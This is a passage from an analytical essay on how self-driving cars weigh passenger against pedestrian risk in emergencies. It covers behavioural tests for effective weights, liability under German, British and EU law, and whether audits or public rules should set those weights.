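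It would be more reliable to work out the weight from what the car does. A car that brakes in this emergency must in effect be giving the passenger a weight above the switching point of about 1.39. Testers could run many simulated scenes with different risks and find the point at which the car switches from one action to the other. Its effective weight is then the ratio between the two changes in risk that swerving would cause:

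$$w_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\text{reduction in the pedestrian's risk}}{\text{increase in the passenger's risk}}$$

The comfort penalty would affect this number even though the code does not link the penalty to passengers' safety. The method would also work on a learned system without explicit weights.

Braking might look like favouritism towards passengers when the car's designers just distrust swerving. To tell which explains the braking, testers could add scenes in which braking endangers the passenger, because a lorry is close behind, and swerving endangers someone on the pavement. A car that favours passengers would swerve here, and one designed to avoid swerving would brake. The test needs risk estimates that both the company and the authority accept, and a manufacturer that knew the scenes in advance could tune the car to pass them.

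### Who pays when a default hurts someone

A pedestrian injured in Germany would normally claim first against the vehicle's keeper, who is liable regardless of fault, and the keeper's insurer. A driver is liable only if at fault. The parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), sets out these principles in a paper on automated driving. When the car has no driver, the keeper or the insurer therefore pays, even though the keeper never chose the weight and the insurer may never have seen it. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

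Britain also makes the insurer pay the victim first and lets it claim against whoever was responsible. The 2024 Act protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must ensure that the car keeps meeting the conditions for its authorisation.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes it easier to hold manufacturers liable. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones. Software now counts as a product. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control, which would cover an update that makes a car's driving profile more aggressive. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. The court must generally presume a defect if the product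 broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

A car that put pedestrians below passengers in an emergency would therefore be in serious trouble in an EU court. The victim would still have to link the weight to the injury. In the example, 30 in 100 pedestrians are seriously hurt when the car brakes, and only 5 in 100 when it swerves. If the estimates are right, the chance that swerving would have spared an injured pedestrian is at least

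$$\frac{0.30-0.05}{0.30} \approx 83\%$$

This would be strong evidence, but an expert would have to rerun the planner with a different weight to produce it. The data that the EU requires cars to record would identify the right software version, but the victim might need a court order to get the rest of what the expert needs.

Responsibility gets harder to trace when one company writes the software and another builds the car. Britain and its vehicle certification agency have suggested approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, so that authorities would not have to repeat the same assessment for every model. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of their paper, they also warn that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The EU directive helps the victim because both the maker of a defective component and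 the maker of the finished product can be liable. The two companies would then have to settle between themselves who chose the default.

Liability could also lead companies to choose weights that approval law forbids. Courts often award more for lost earnings when the victim earned more, so a company that tuned its planner to minimise expected compensation would have a reason to favour high earners. The German and EU bans on using personal characteristics would have to prevent this.

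### Makers under audit, or numbers set in public

The best argument for leaving weights to manufacturers is that a weight has no fixed meaning outside the planner that uses it. The same weight can produce opposite manoeuvres under different injury models, and a learned system may have no such number at all. If parliament wrote a weight into law, it could easily regulate the one part of the design that engineers can work around.

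Audits can also handle a system that changes. The UN working group expects at least two rounds of amendments by January 2029, while a company may update its cars every few weeks. An auditor who examines how the company chooses and checks its weights can keep up with those updates better than a legislature that has to approve each new value.

Leaving the choice to companies also makes them answerable for it. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. It could use that defence if the law had fixed the weight, but not if it had chosen the weight itself, even if an authority had approved the car.

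But an audit mostly tests a company against standards the company has helped to set. If a manufacturer adopts an acceptance criterion based on total injuries, an auditor can confirm that the car meets it without asking who was injured. The company also has a commercial reason to favour passengers, which worried Contissa and colleagues. Participants in the British workshops wanted the government to set the standard instead.

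Governments are used to making such decisions openly. When British officials choose between road schemes, they use published values for preventing deaths and injuries and for saving travellers' time. They could use the same values to judge whether cars should slow down at a crossing. People could then criticise the values and appeal against them, which they cannot do when the values are in a company's code.

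These arguments mostly concern different parts of the decision. The technical objection applies to rules that fix numbers inside the software. It is much weaker against rules that fix what the car must do, such as how much room it leaves a cyclist, or the effective weight it may show in a set of test scenes. A legislature could set those limits and let companies choose how to meet them, with auditors checking what the tests miss.

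Regulators could then monitor the same behaviour after approval. In research presented to the UN working group in October, the European Commission tested measures of risky driving on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead was among the best measures. Using it to compare one crash with one stretch of normal driving would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time. If authorities collected such measures separately for pedestrians, cyclists and cars, they could detect a change in how a fleet distributes risk among them before it appeared in injury statistics. Companies would object to handing over so much data, and some of it would reveal where passengers had travelled, so authorities would need rules on how long to keep it and who may see it.
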